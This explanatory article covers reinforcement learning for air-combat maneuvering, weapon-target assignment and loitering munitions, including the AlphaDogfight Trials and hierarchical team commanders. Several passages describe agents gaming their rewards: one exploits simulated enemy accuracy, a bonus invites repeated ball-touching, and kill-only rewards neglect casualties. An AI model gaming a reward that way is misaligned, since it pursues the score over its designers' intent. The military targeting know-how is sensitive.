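# Reinforcement learning for military decision-making: maneuver choice, weapon-target assignment and loitering munition control

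## What is reinforcement learning, and which combat decisions is it applied to?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. The program receives a numerical score for what it tries, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make moves that tend to lead to higher total scores more likely. The method became famous through games, including backgammon in the 1990s, Atari video games in 2013, and later Go and StarCraft II. By 2011 researchers had tried it on a small simulated combat problem, assigning air-defense weapons to enemy aircraft. Most of the work on combat decisions dates from the late 2010s onward, nearly all of it in simulation, although a few of the resulting programs have flown real jets.

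Military uses of reinforcement learning include battlefield decisions, vehicle control, logistics, cybersecurity and personnel training, according to *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Airbus and the German armed forces. Three decisions are especially close to the use of force: how an aircraft should maneuver against an opponent, which weapon (if any) should engage which target, and how to steer a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area before striking.

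Much of the air-combat work aims to produce better simulated opponents for pilot training, a more modest purpose than its titles suggest. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) starts from the problem that simulated enemies behave predictably and instructors have to steer many of them by hand. A program that wins simulated dogfights may therefore be intended only for training. Other groups do aim to develop uncrewed combat aircraft, and for them it hardly matters whether the behavior looks human.

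### The training loop

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment, here usually a combat simulator. In *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, Kelly, Pevey and Roach give an example from a US Army simulator. One simulated unit has to destroy an enemy that patrols a loop through a town's streets, and occupy the town. Both sides may fire at any time.

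Each pass through the loop begins with an observation, in this case a list of numbers giving the unit's own speed, heading and health, its distance from the town and from nearby buildings, and the enemy's speed, heading, distance, bearing and health. The policy, a learned rule that is usually a neural network, turns those numbers into an action: how far to move, in what direction, and whether to fire. The simulator then advances, and a function written by the designers calculates the reward. Kelly and colleagues summed terms for time and speed, distance to the destination, the unit's own health and the enemy's health, along with a penalty for leaving the area.

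In the last step, the update, the training algorithm uses a batch of these records to adjust the network's weights slightly and increase the expected total reward. The loop then repeats. When an engagement ends, the simulator resets, often to a different starting position, and a new engagement starts. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, so the finished policy observes and acts but no longer learns.

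Researchers formalize this loop as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the Markov assumption to mean that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward.

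In combat, an agent rarely observes everything it needs to predict what will happen next, a problem called partial observability. It may see where an opponent is without knowing its fuel level or its pilot's intentions, and a single snapshot of position doesn't show speed. One common remedy is to give the network a short history of observations. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the last four frames of the screen in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Another is to use a network with an internal memory. Neither method can recover information the sensors never captured. A separate problem arises when the opponent is also learning, because the transition function then changes during training and a move that used to work may stop working.

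### Return and value

Training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an engagement with later ones discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return from the start is

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an invented three-step engagement, the agent closes in (reward 0), takes some damage (−0.2) and wins (+1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.63.

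A more cautious approach might avoid the damage but win only at the fifth step. Its return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so training would favor caution. If γ is lowered to 0.8, the ranking reverses, because the faster win with damage is worth 0.48 and the slower win without damage is worth 0.41. The discount factor and the size of the damage penalty together determine the tradeoff between speed and damage, even though nobody specified it explicitly.

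The discount factor, γ, also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. In an example from the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. That may be long enough for holding an aircraft steady but far too short for deciding whether to save a missile.

The return from a single engagement depends partly on luck. The value function gives the average return a policy gets from a given state onward. If a policy wins seven engagements in ten from some position, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that position has a value of 0.4, ignoring discounting. The action-value function, written Q, gives the average return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. If turning left from that position has an action-value of 0.5, it is 0.1 better than the policy's average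 choice there. This difference is called the advantage, and several algorithms train the policy to choose actions with a positive advantage more often.

The Bellman equation defines the value of a state recursively, as the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore learn after each step by comparing its estimate for the state it left with the reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state. It can instead wait for the complete return, which avoids basing one estimate on another but makes the estimates vary more from one engagement to the next.

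### A score in place of an answer

Most familiar machine learning is supervised, meaning that each training example comes with the right answer, such as an aerial photograph labeled "truck". The algorithm adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the label. Supervised learning for maneuvering an aircraft would require a large set of situations, each labeled with the correct stick movement. Recordings of expert pilots can supply something similar, and training on them is called imitation learning, but the program also learns the pilots' mistakes.

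A reward carries much less information than a label in supervised learning. It measures how well things went, but doesn't identify which action was responsible or what would have been better. Mnih and colleagues describe rewards as often sparse, noisy and delayed, and they can arrive thousands of steps after the action that led to them. They also point to a difference that matters at least as much in practice, which is that a supervised data set is fixed, while a reinforcement learner generates its own data, and the data change as its behavior changes. A policy that always breaks left, for example, collects no data on breaking right.

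Designers state the desired outcome through the reward function. They also set the discount factor, the available actions, what the agent can observe and the opponents it meets. They leave the agent to learn which behavior earns the reward. In the town scenario, the reward covered destination, health and time, and no rule mentioned concealment. The agent still moved along a tree line behind buildings, waited for the enemy to stop patrolling, and then fired.

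Kelly and colleagues consider this novelty a strength and attribute it to the agent having essentially no rules beyond finding a way to win. They also concede that the agent's poor shooting was partly responsible. Their evidence is thin because it includes only selected animations and the developers' star ratings of their own system, with no win rates.

The same freedom causes problems when the reward leaves out something the designers want. In a military example from Möbius and colleagues, units rewarded only for eliminating enemies, and not for avoiding casualties or completing objectives, may put eliminating enemies ahead of everything else. Such a policy would maximize the reward as written. Much of the dispute over whether these weapons are predictable is about this gap between the reward and what the designers intended.

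### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward, given only for the final result (win, loss or draw), is the most direct way to state what a commander wants. It leaves little room for misdescribing the goal, at least when the goal is to win. But an untrained agent almost never wins, so nearly every engagement returns the same reward, and the agent learns little from it.

Even rewards that arrive earlier can be too rare. In the OneSAF work, the agent learned to move quickly and smoothly because it received feedback at every simulation step on whether it was getting closer, but it did not learn to fire well. Kelly and colleagues attribute the poor firing to the delay between a fire command and its effect, and to how rarely the agent met the enemy.

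Designers commonly speed up learning through reward shaping, which adds hand-written rewards for intermediate behavior, such as pointing toward the opponent or keeping a safe altitude. The agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of pursuing its main goal. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

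One form of shaping provably avoids this. The designers give every state a potential Φ, a number for how promising it looks, and at each step add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Over a whole engagement the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent gains nothing by approaching the ball and backing away again. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. The agent's actions can't change that amount, so the best policy stays the same.

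Many combat rewards are not sparse, often for good reason. A penalty for damage, for example, expresses a real preference about how to win. But each added term also brings the designers closer to prescribing the agent's behavior, so results from an agent trained with a heavily shaped reward are weaker evidence that it discovered anything. Some researchers instead keep the sparse reward and adjust task difficulty automatically.

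### Exploration, self-play and the main algorithms

An agent has to explore, because if it always takes the action it currently rates highest, it will never find out whether another was better. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks a random action some fraction of the time. Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random play, reduced the random share to one action in ten over the first million frames, and kept it there for the remaining nine million.

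Choosing a random action at every step works poorly for vehicles, because control inputs that change direction ten times a second largely cancel out. An aircraft flying that way is unlikely to end up behind an opponent. One fix is to repeat a random action for several steps. Other algorithms learn a probability for each action and explore by sampling from those probabilities.

The agent also needs an opponent to train against. Scripted opponents are easy to supply, but a policy can learn to beat the script and little else. In self-play, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level this way. Early attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. One explanation was that dice force backgammon players into varied positions, so the agent explores without needing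 a separate method for it. Self-play has since worked in Go, with far larger networks and with search. However, it exposes the agent only to tactics that the agent and its earlier copies have found, and a human enemy may use others.

Three families of algorithm recur in the military literature.

**Deep Q-learning** trains a network to estimate the action-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has one output per action; the Atari games needed between 4 and 18. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action taken closer to the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so that one stretch of similar experience does not dominate training. The method suits choosing from a short list of maneuvers, but it fits poorly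 where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a rate of turn, because there is no finite list of actions to compare.

**Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG)** handles continuous actions by training an actor network that outputs an action and a critic network that estimates that action's value. The algorithm improves the critic much as deep Q-learning would, then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. It too learns from a replay memory. Gorton and colleagues note reports that DDPG can be unstable and sensitive to its settings, which is a reason to be wary of any comparison in which a DDPG baseline does badly. Kelly and colleagues used TD3, a later refinement.

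**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** adjusts the policy directly, using fresh experience from the current version, and limits how far each update can move it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the training objective uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the action turned out well, increasing the ratio beyond a set limit, such as 1.2, does not improve the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit, although a single task accounts for the negative average. PPO can either choose from a fixed list of actions or set continuous controls.

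### Why training takes place in simulators

All of these methods need a great deal of experience to learn. Möbius and colleagues trained an agent to command companies in a battalion-level wargame, which took a billion simulation steps. One server with a 64-core processor and two graphics cards ran them in seven days, or roughly 1,650 steps a second. At one step per second, the same training would take nearly 32 years, and it would take even longer in a real exercise because a company needs more than a second to carry out an order.

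Agents also train in simulators because exploration means deliberately risking mistakes, and a simulated crash does no real damage. Simulators can restart thousands of engagements from chosen positions and provide exact information that no sensor reports reliably. In the town scenario, for example, the reward depended on the enemy's exact health, which the agent also received as an input.

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to the simulator, including its flaws. In one run, the OneSAF agent located the enemy, withdrew, and fired from far away. Kelly and colleagues suggest that it may have been taking advantage of how accurately the simulated enemy shoots at long range. If so, the tactic's value depends on whether real enemies shoot like that. The difference between performance in simulation and in the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap.

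### Three kinds of decision

A learning agent faces different demands in maneuver, assignment and munition control. The table gives rough orders of magnitude, and practice varies between systems.

| Decision | Time scale | Options | Usual human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maneuver | Fractions of a second to a few seconds per choice | A short menu of maneuvers, or continuous flight controls | Pilot on board, or a supervisor who can take over |
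| Weapon-target assignment | Seconds to minutes per allocation | Grows exponentially with the number of weapons | Operator or commander who approves or overrides a proposal |
| Control of one loitering munition | Continual steering during a flight of minutes to hours | Continuous steering, plus waiting, striking or breaking off | Remote operator who authorizes the strike |

Maneuver choice is the most similar of the three decisions to the games and robot tasks on which researchers developed reinforcement learning algorithms. Feedback comes quickly, and a poor turn is sometimes recoverable.

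Weapon-target assignment is hard because there are so many possible allocations. With ten weapons and ten targets, and the option of holding each weapon back, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. That is too many for a network to have a separate output for each, so designers have to break the decision into parts. Each decision also affects later ones, since an interceptor fired at the first wave is not available for the second. This delayed effect is the main argument for treating assignment as a sequential problem, because conventional optimization already handles many one-off allocations well.

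The phrase "autonomous loitering munition" can cover an agent that only steers toward a point a person has chosen, or one that selects the target or decides to strike it, so it is important to ask which decision the agent makes. Steering is a flight-control problem, and success at it is no evidence that an agent can competently make the other decisions, which are about force.

Target recognition, such as telling a tank from a tractor in an image, is a separate technology from these agents. It usually relies on supervised learning from labeled pictures, and its output may become part of an agent's observation. In many of the experiments, though, the simulator provides the enemy's position and identity, so the win rate does not measure recognition.

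Language models that advise military staffs learned most of what they can do by predicting text, and they produce text for a person to read. Developers also tune language models with PPO, the method from which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) departs, so their training algorithms overlap with those of combat agents. They differ from combat agents in the task that earns the reward and in where the output goes. The wargame agent of Möbius and colleagues resembles a language model in that it receives its objective in ordinary language and issues orders as short strings from a vocabulary of 22 words and symbols, including "attack", "move" and "observe". But it learned from rewards in a combat simulator, and its orders go directly to simulated units, which carry them out.

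## How do agents learn to maneuver in air combat?

Most air combat research has concentrated on dogfights, close-range fights in which the pilots can see each other, usually with one aircraft on each side. Dogfights give an agent faster feedback than fights beyond visual range, which depend more on radar and missiles and have a longer delay between a decision and its result. The open-source flight simulator JSBSim also models an F-16 in enough detail to make the flying realistic. How well an agent learns to dogfight depends heavily on what its designers let it observe, which actions they give it and what they reward.

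### What the agent observes

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN, one of the best-documented dogfighting agents. Pope and colleagues built it for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that ended in August 2020. The contest simulator gave each agent its own position, speed, orientation, fuel and control-surface positions, along with the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health. The simulator added no sensor noise, whereas a real fighter could only estimate most of the information about its opponent.

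An agent with perfect information never has to search for its opponent, or decide what to do after losing sight of it, so it learns neither skill. Designers also withhold information on purpose. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) left out latitude and longitude so that their agent would not tie a maneuver to one place on the map. Lockheed's team left out the opponent's health, which was available in the simulator, and later suspected that they had lost engagements because of this.

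### From a menu of maneuvers to stick and throttle

The simplest agents choose from a fixed list of maneuvers. *Maneuver Decision of UAV in Short Range Air Combat* trained a deep Q-network to do this in phases, starting with basic situations and moving on to confrontation. A short list speeds up learning because the agent has few options to compare and doesn't have to discover how to fly each one. But according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Strategies for Close-Range Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a few maneuvers of fixed size keep the agent from using the aircraft's full maneuverability. For example, if the only left turn on the list is a hard one, the agent can't learn when a gentle one would be better.

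At the other extreme, PHANG-MAN set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second, so in principle it could fly any path the aircraft could. But it had to learn to fly before it could learn combat, and some of its networks trained for up to a month on a large cloud server.

Tiny errors can also build up when an agent makes 50 decisions a second. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different models of graphics processor. Over an engagement, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected hardware rounding but did not confirm it, and dealt with the problem by dropping the later decimal places of the inputs and outputs.

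In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open-source simulator for combat beyond visual range, the agent sets a desired heading, altitude and speed and decides when to release a weapon, while a conventional controller for each aircraft type works out the stick movements. The same policy can therefore fly an F-15, F-16, F/A-18 or F-22, but only through maneuvers the controller can perform. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) lets the agent operate the flight controls of a simulated F-16 directly and choose at each step whether to fire a missile, fire the gun, use a countermeasure or do none of these.

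### Rewards written by hand

The contest simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent. An untrained agent rarely causes damage, because it has to point its nose almost exactly at the other aircraft from close range. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for pointing toward the opponent, getting behind it and closing in from there. They also penalized the agent for letting the opponent do the same, for flying too low and for getting so close that it might overshoot. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched playbacks, and the team revised the rewards until it was satisfied with the agent's behavior.

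These choices affected tactics. A policy rewarded for being behind the opponent maneuvered toward its tail, while policies without that reward learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Commentators on the contest emphasized the agents' aggression, and in Lockheed's case at least part of it came from the designers' decision to leave out this reward term.

A reward can also prescribe an entire maneuver. At Turkish Aerospace, Cilan and colleagues trained agents to fly loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half loop followed by a half roll) in simulations of the F-16 and the company's Hurjet trainer. The reward depended on how closely the aircraft's roll, climb angle, heading and speed matched a reference at each moment. The reference was either a test pilot's recorded flight or a cleaner, mathematically constructed version of it. A penalty discouraged abrupt control movements.

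Cilan and colleagues' agents are meant for teaching pilots aerobatics, so they face no opponent and learn no tactics. Their skill depended closely on the training conditions. They could fly a loop from some starting altitudes that training had not included, probably because a loop itself passes through many altitudes. They flew the lateral loop, which stays at a constant altitude, much worse when that altitude changed, unless training had varied it. Cilan and colleagues say the agents match the quality of a professional pilot, which here means following a given path smoothly.

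### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger program meant to build trust in automated air combat and end with flights in full-size aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the goal is for a pilot to command a team of drones while software handles each aircraft's tactics.

Eight teams reached the trials, with entries ranging from hand-written rules to networks trained end to end. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator on top of JSBSim and supplied scripted opponents. Host (2020) reported in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the teams flew against five of these opponents in the first of three rounds. Over the three days of the last round, the teams faced the laboratory's agents, then each other in a round robin, and finally the top four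 met in a knockout, with 20 engagements per match.

The rules used a simplified gun that did damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and an engagement still undecided after five minutes was a draw.

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Its agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The pilot scored no hits, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Heron trained its agent in a league of rivals with different rewards, network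 designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and credited the league with making the agent robust. The runner-up, PHANG-MAN, also won 5–0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

A human pilot is a more independent opponent than most agents in this literature face. Lockheed's agent trained only against programs, although fighter pilots had helped design it and had flown against it during development. The score alone makes it likely that each agent was better than the pilot under these rules, but five engagements are too few to show by how much. An agent that wins only 55 percent of the time would still win five in a row about once in twenty attempts. The pilot never hit Heron's agent, which is stronger evidence of a wide margin.

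The rules also favored software. The agents received the opponent's exact position and motion 50 times a second, while the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and tracked the opponent by eye. He had help from a simplified instrument display, an icon pointing to the opponent when it was out of view, and a red flash when he was being hit. Neither side had missiles or wingmen, and ammunition was unlimited.

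Head-on attacks worked well under these conditions. In the final between the two programs, PHANG-MAN usually did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, but Heron's agent often had little health left afterward, which in a real jet would mean heavy damage. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and low altitude as the ways to lose. They don't mention collisions, an obvious danger when two fighters fly straight at each other.

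In a speech opening the competition, DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. He spoke before the final results were in, and they covered only gunfights with perfect information.

### A selector and three specialized policies

PHANG-MAN has two layers. The lower layer contains three separately trained policies, each of which can fly the aircraft and fight a whole engagement. The control-zone policy tries to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent can't shake it off. The aggressive shooter seeks close shots that do the most damage, at the risk of a counterattack. The conservative shooter values a firing position equally at any distance and focuses on holding it. Ten times a second, a selector in the upper layer chooses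 which of the three to activate based on the situation.

The team trained the lower policies first, starting the control-zone policy from a wide range of positions and the shooters mostly from positions where one aircraft could already fire. It then froze all three and trained the selector with a reward much closer to the contest's damage score. Freezing them meant the selector did not have to adapt to policies that were still changing.

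Both layers learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm related to DDPG. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions, and training rewards varied actions to encourage exploration. An automatic curriculum chose opponents based on the agent's results. The agent first faced easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the curriculum added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, and gradually scheduled more engagements against those it struggled to beat.

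Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions in the contest simulator, each for 100 engagements against each of three opponents. The version they submitted won 191 of its 300 engagements, lost 57 and drew 52. Two of the opponents were PHANG-MAN's own shooter policies flying alone, and the third was its first hierarchical version, so none was independent. The team also chose which version to submit by its score on this test, so the score probably overstates that version's strength. The test is reasonable evidence that switching between policies beats using one shooter throughout. PHANG-MAN's second place in the contest is much better evidence of its strength against unfamiliar opponents.

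PHANG-MAN lost the final to Heron's agent despite landing 7 percent more shots. It fired from farther away, so each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and reposition for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this behavior. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that exchanges of fire would last long enough to learn from, which made preparing for the next pass a sensible tactic. PHANG-MAN also had no data on the opponent's health, so it couldn't adjust when one more hit would win.

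### A commander for a team of aircraft

The number of possible joint actions rises exponentially with the number of aircraft on a team. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), from a Swiss project involving the defense research office Armasuisse, addresses this by separating command from control. A commander policy assigns each aircraft either to escape or to fight a particular opponent, and a lower-level policy chooses the turns, speed and shots. Aircraft of the same type share fight and escape policies, so each one learns from the experience of the whole group.

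The group built its own two-dimensional simulator, in which every aircraft stays at a constant altitude, so an agent trained there can't learn to trade height for speed, a basic part of real dogfighting. The group trained the fight policy in five stages, against opponents that first stood still, then moved at random, followed a script, used an earlier learned policy, and finally drew on a mixture of earlier policies. It then froze the lower-level policies and trained the commander in three-against-three engagements.

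The 2023 commander helped small teams, but its advantage shrank as the teams grew. Across 1,000 test engagements per setting, results moved toward draws and equal numbers of wins and losses, roughly what the group would have expected without a commander. One explanation the group gave was that the commander's input covered at most three opponents around each aircraft. Another was that opponents sometimes switched abruptly from fighting to fleeing.

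Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues presented a revised system in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They compared 16 versions of the commander, again in two dimensions and with 1,000 three-against-three engagements each. The table shows the best version and four others that each differ from it in one respect.

| Commander | Wins | Losses | Draws |
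|---|---|---|---|
| Best version: considers the two nearest opponents, picks the target, earns a bonus for good tactical choices | 63.7% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| One network commands all the aircraft jointly | 59.1% | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| No bonus for tactical choices | 55.9% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Orders fight or escape but doesn't pick the target | 53.5% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Considers three opponents | 48.2% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

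Over 1,000 engagements, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so most of these gaps are too large to be due to luck in the test engagements. Retraining the same design might still produce a somewhat different commander. The last row is the most surprising, because a commander that considered more opponents and had more options did worse. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that considering only two opponents made the task easier to learn.

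The opponents flew the same trained fight and escape policies as the agent's side, but without a commander. They switched between the two at random, fighting about three times as often as fleeing. Since both sides had the same piloting skills and ammunition, this setup isolates the commander's contribution fairly well, but it shows little about how the team would do against other pilots or programs. When the opponents always fought, the win rate fell to about 50 percent and losses rose, so part of the commander's margin seems to have come from opponents fleeing at random.

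Larger teams remained a problem. The commander won more than half of its engagements with equal teams of two to five aircraft. When outnumbered two to four or three to five, it won, lost and drew about equally often. At ten against ten and fifteen against fifteen, most engagements were draws even with twice as much time, partly because an engagement counted as a draw if each side had even one aircraft left. Wins still outnumbered losses in these large engagements, which was an improvement on 2023.

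The 2025 experiments also show how hand-written rewards affect behavior. The original reward penalized an aircraft for hitting a friendly one. Penalizing the aircraft that was hit as well reduced friendly fire but produced more draws. Selmonaj and colleagues kept the original reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance, though a military might well make the opposite choice. In another test, they rewarded fleeing aircraft for speed and distance from the enemy, but the aircraft flew out of the permitted area more often, and penalties alone worked better.

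One term in the fight reward looks wrong as printed. Its stated purpose is to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula gives a larger reward for a kill when the agent has fired more and has less ammunition left. This may only be a misprint.

Selmonaj and colleagues report that their commander clearly beat a standard agent without a hierarchy. The comparison is lopsided because the standard agent trained only against scripted opponents, without the five-stage curriculum. Its reward also included a distance bonus similar to one that had done slightly worse in their escape experiments.

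### Human opponents and newer simulators

Yang, Shan and Zhang (2025), in *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning*, report that their agent won more than 75 percent of its engagements against humans on average, and more than 90 percent against agents trained by conventional single-agent methods. The researchers' affiliations include China's Northwestern Polytechnical University and a unit of the People's Liberation Army. They trained the agent through self-play in a detailed F-16 simulation, using a curriculum, expert strategies, an extra reward for curiosity and a network with internal memory.

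*Air combat intelligent decision-making method based on self-play and deep reinforcement learning* (Shan and Zhang, 2023) had pointed out that it is hard to script an opponent good enough to teach a strong agent anything, and self-play was meant to solve this problem. The agent in the 2025 experiments had probably learned from copies of itself and expert strategies, not from fighting the humans it was tested against, which would make them an independent test. But the abstract gives the win rate without the number of engagements or the humans' flying experience. Winning three times in four would be impressive against fighter instructors but not against students new to the simulator. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence of how the agent would do against skilled opponents, since it compares the agent with other learning methods. The 2025 paper also reports that the agent's flight paths closely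 resemble those of human pilots, which makes it more attractive for pilot training.

Such results are difficult to compare across groups because each group tends to use its own simulator, weapons and opponents. Sun and Tan built BVR Sim partly to address this. It provides several aircraft, configurable sensors and weapons, scripted opponents and connections to standard training software. Their experiments with two multi-agent relatives of PPO check that the system works as a whole, but don't show that the resulting tactics are good. A common simulator would make win rates easier to compare, but any group can train against its scripted opponents, so a high score could still reflect familiarity with them. The AlphaDogfight Trials avoided much of this problem by making each team face agents that other teams had built.

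## How can an agent learn from wins and losses alone?

Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN fought differently depending on whether its designers rewarded it for getting behind the opponent. Designers can avoid such side effects by rewarding only the result, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They then don't have to decide in advance what counts as good flying, but the agent learns much more slowly and may never start learning at all.

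### Why sparse rewards stall learning

PPO learns from the difference between an engagement's result and the policy's usual result, so it has nothing to learn from when every engagement in a batch ends in a draw or every one ends in a loss.

Suppose an untrained agent wins one engagement in 1,000. It needs about 1,000 engagements on average to get its first win, and has a 37 percent chance of winning none of the first 1,000. If easier starting positions raise its chance of winning to 1 in 10, the average wait falls to about 10 engagements. A single win also teaches the agent little, because the algorithm has no way to identify which of several hundred actions mattered, so it makes all of them more likely. The useful actions stand out only after many wins, and an agent that wins 1 in 10 gets about 100 wins from the same 1,000 engagements.

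Early wins are rare because the agent has to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance, as Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*. If winning took ten right choices in a row, and random play got each one right half the time, the agent would win an average of once in 1,024 engagements. Real engagements involve far more choices, although most wrong choices don't rule out a win.

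Many groups therefore add other rewards. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) acknowledges that Piao and colleagues trained agents for combat beyond visual range on kills alone. But it argues that relying on the final result often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable, and its own reward includes terms for tactical advantage and missile threats. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty in a two-player game, where standard algorithms could not learn to play well from rewards of +1 and −1.

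### When shaping changes the goal

Reward shaping can change which policy is best. The exception is the potential-based form described earlier, which Andrew Ng and colleagues identified in 1999. It leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the final state has a potential of zero.

Suppose the designers give the position behind an opponent a potential of 0.5 and every other position a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when it gets behind the opponent and loses 0.5 when it leaves or the engagement ends, so staying there adds no reward. If the designers instead gave a reward of 0.01 for every step behind the opponent, the agent would receive as much in 100 steps as from a win. Training might then favor following the opponent over shooting it down.

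*DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a method for teams of aircraft, gives each aircraft a bonus at every step. The bonus is larger the closer the nearest enemy is and the more directly the aircraft flies toward it. Ng's guarantee does not cover this bonus, though the method's rewards for victories and kills may well outweigh it. The designers chose not to reward teamwork, such as several aircraft attacking the same enemy, and report that it emerged anyway. They credit the network's design and an additional training task on target priority, which is itself a hand-made hint.

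The requirement about the final state is easy to miss. In the two-player game from *Reinforcement Learning*, the designers added a reward for damage inflicted and a penalty for damage received. Over a match, these add up to a total that depends on the final damage and generally isn't zero, so the agent is rewarded for its margin of victory as well as for winning. A policy that wins 55 percent of its matches by a wide margin could outscore one that wins 60 percent narrowly. The designers chose the reward to agree with the win rate on average, but they say users can change its weights to make the agent more or less aggressive.

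Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change the policy an agent learns, because training may stop well short of the best one. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from an online strategy game. The previous best agent used potential-based shaping and won 71.9 percent of its games against a version trained without it, which had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent learned from wins and losses alone, in self-play games that averaged about 730 turns, and still reached superhuman play.

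Computing time probably explains much of the difference. The Generals.io team ran a controlled comparison with four training runs for each reward. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 percent, and the best unshaped run was rated higher than two of the four shaped runs. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience as the agents in this comparison. The team hypothesizes that the advantage of shaping keeps shrinking with more training.

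A sparse reward can even work better than a dense one. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones that trained against each other with a sparse reward won 91 percent of their races on average against three alternatives, although they won only 62 percent against one of them on one track. Drones that trained alone rarely did better with a sparse reward. Racing may suit this approach unusually well because a race between two beginners can still produce a winner, whereas a missile duel between beginners tends to end with both missing.

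For air combat, Zhu and colleagues developed an algorithm that follows a continuous path between a task with a hand-written reward and the original task with a sparse one. The agent won more than 98.3 percent of engagements against an aircraft in level flight, and an average of 67.4 percent against agents trained with only one of the two rewards. The second result is more informative because those agents could fight back. In both tests, the aim was to reach a favorable position within firing range, not to hit the opponent.

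### Starting closer to a win

A curriculum makes early wins more likely by changing the tasks, and it can do this without changing the reward. In the ten-choice example, an agent that starts with seven choices already made correctly needs only three more, which random play gets right one time in eight.

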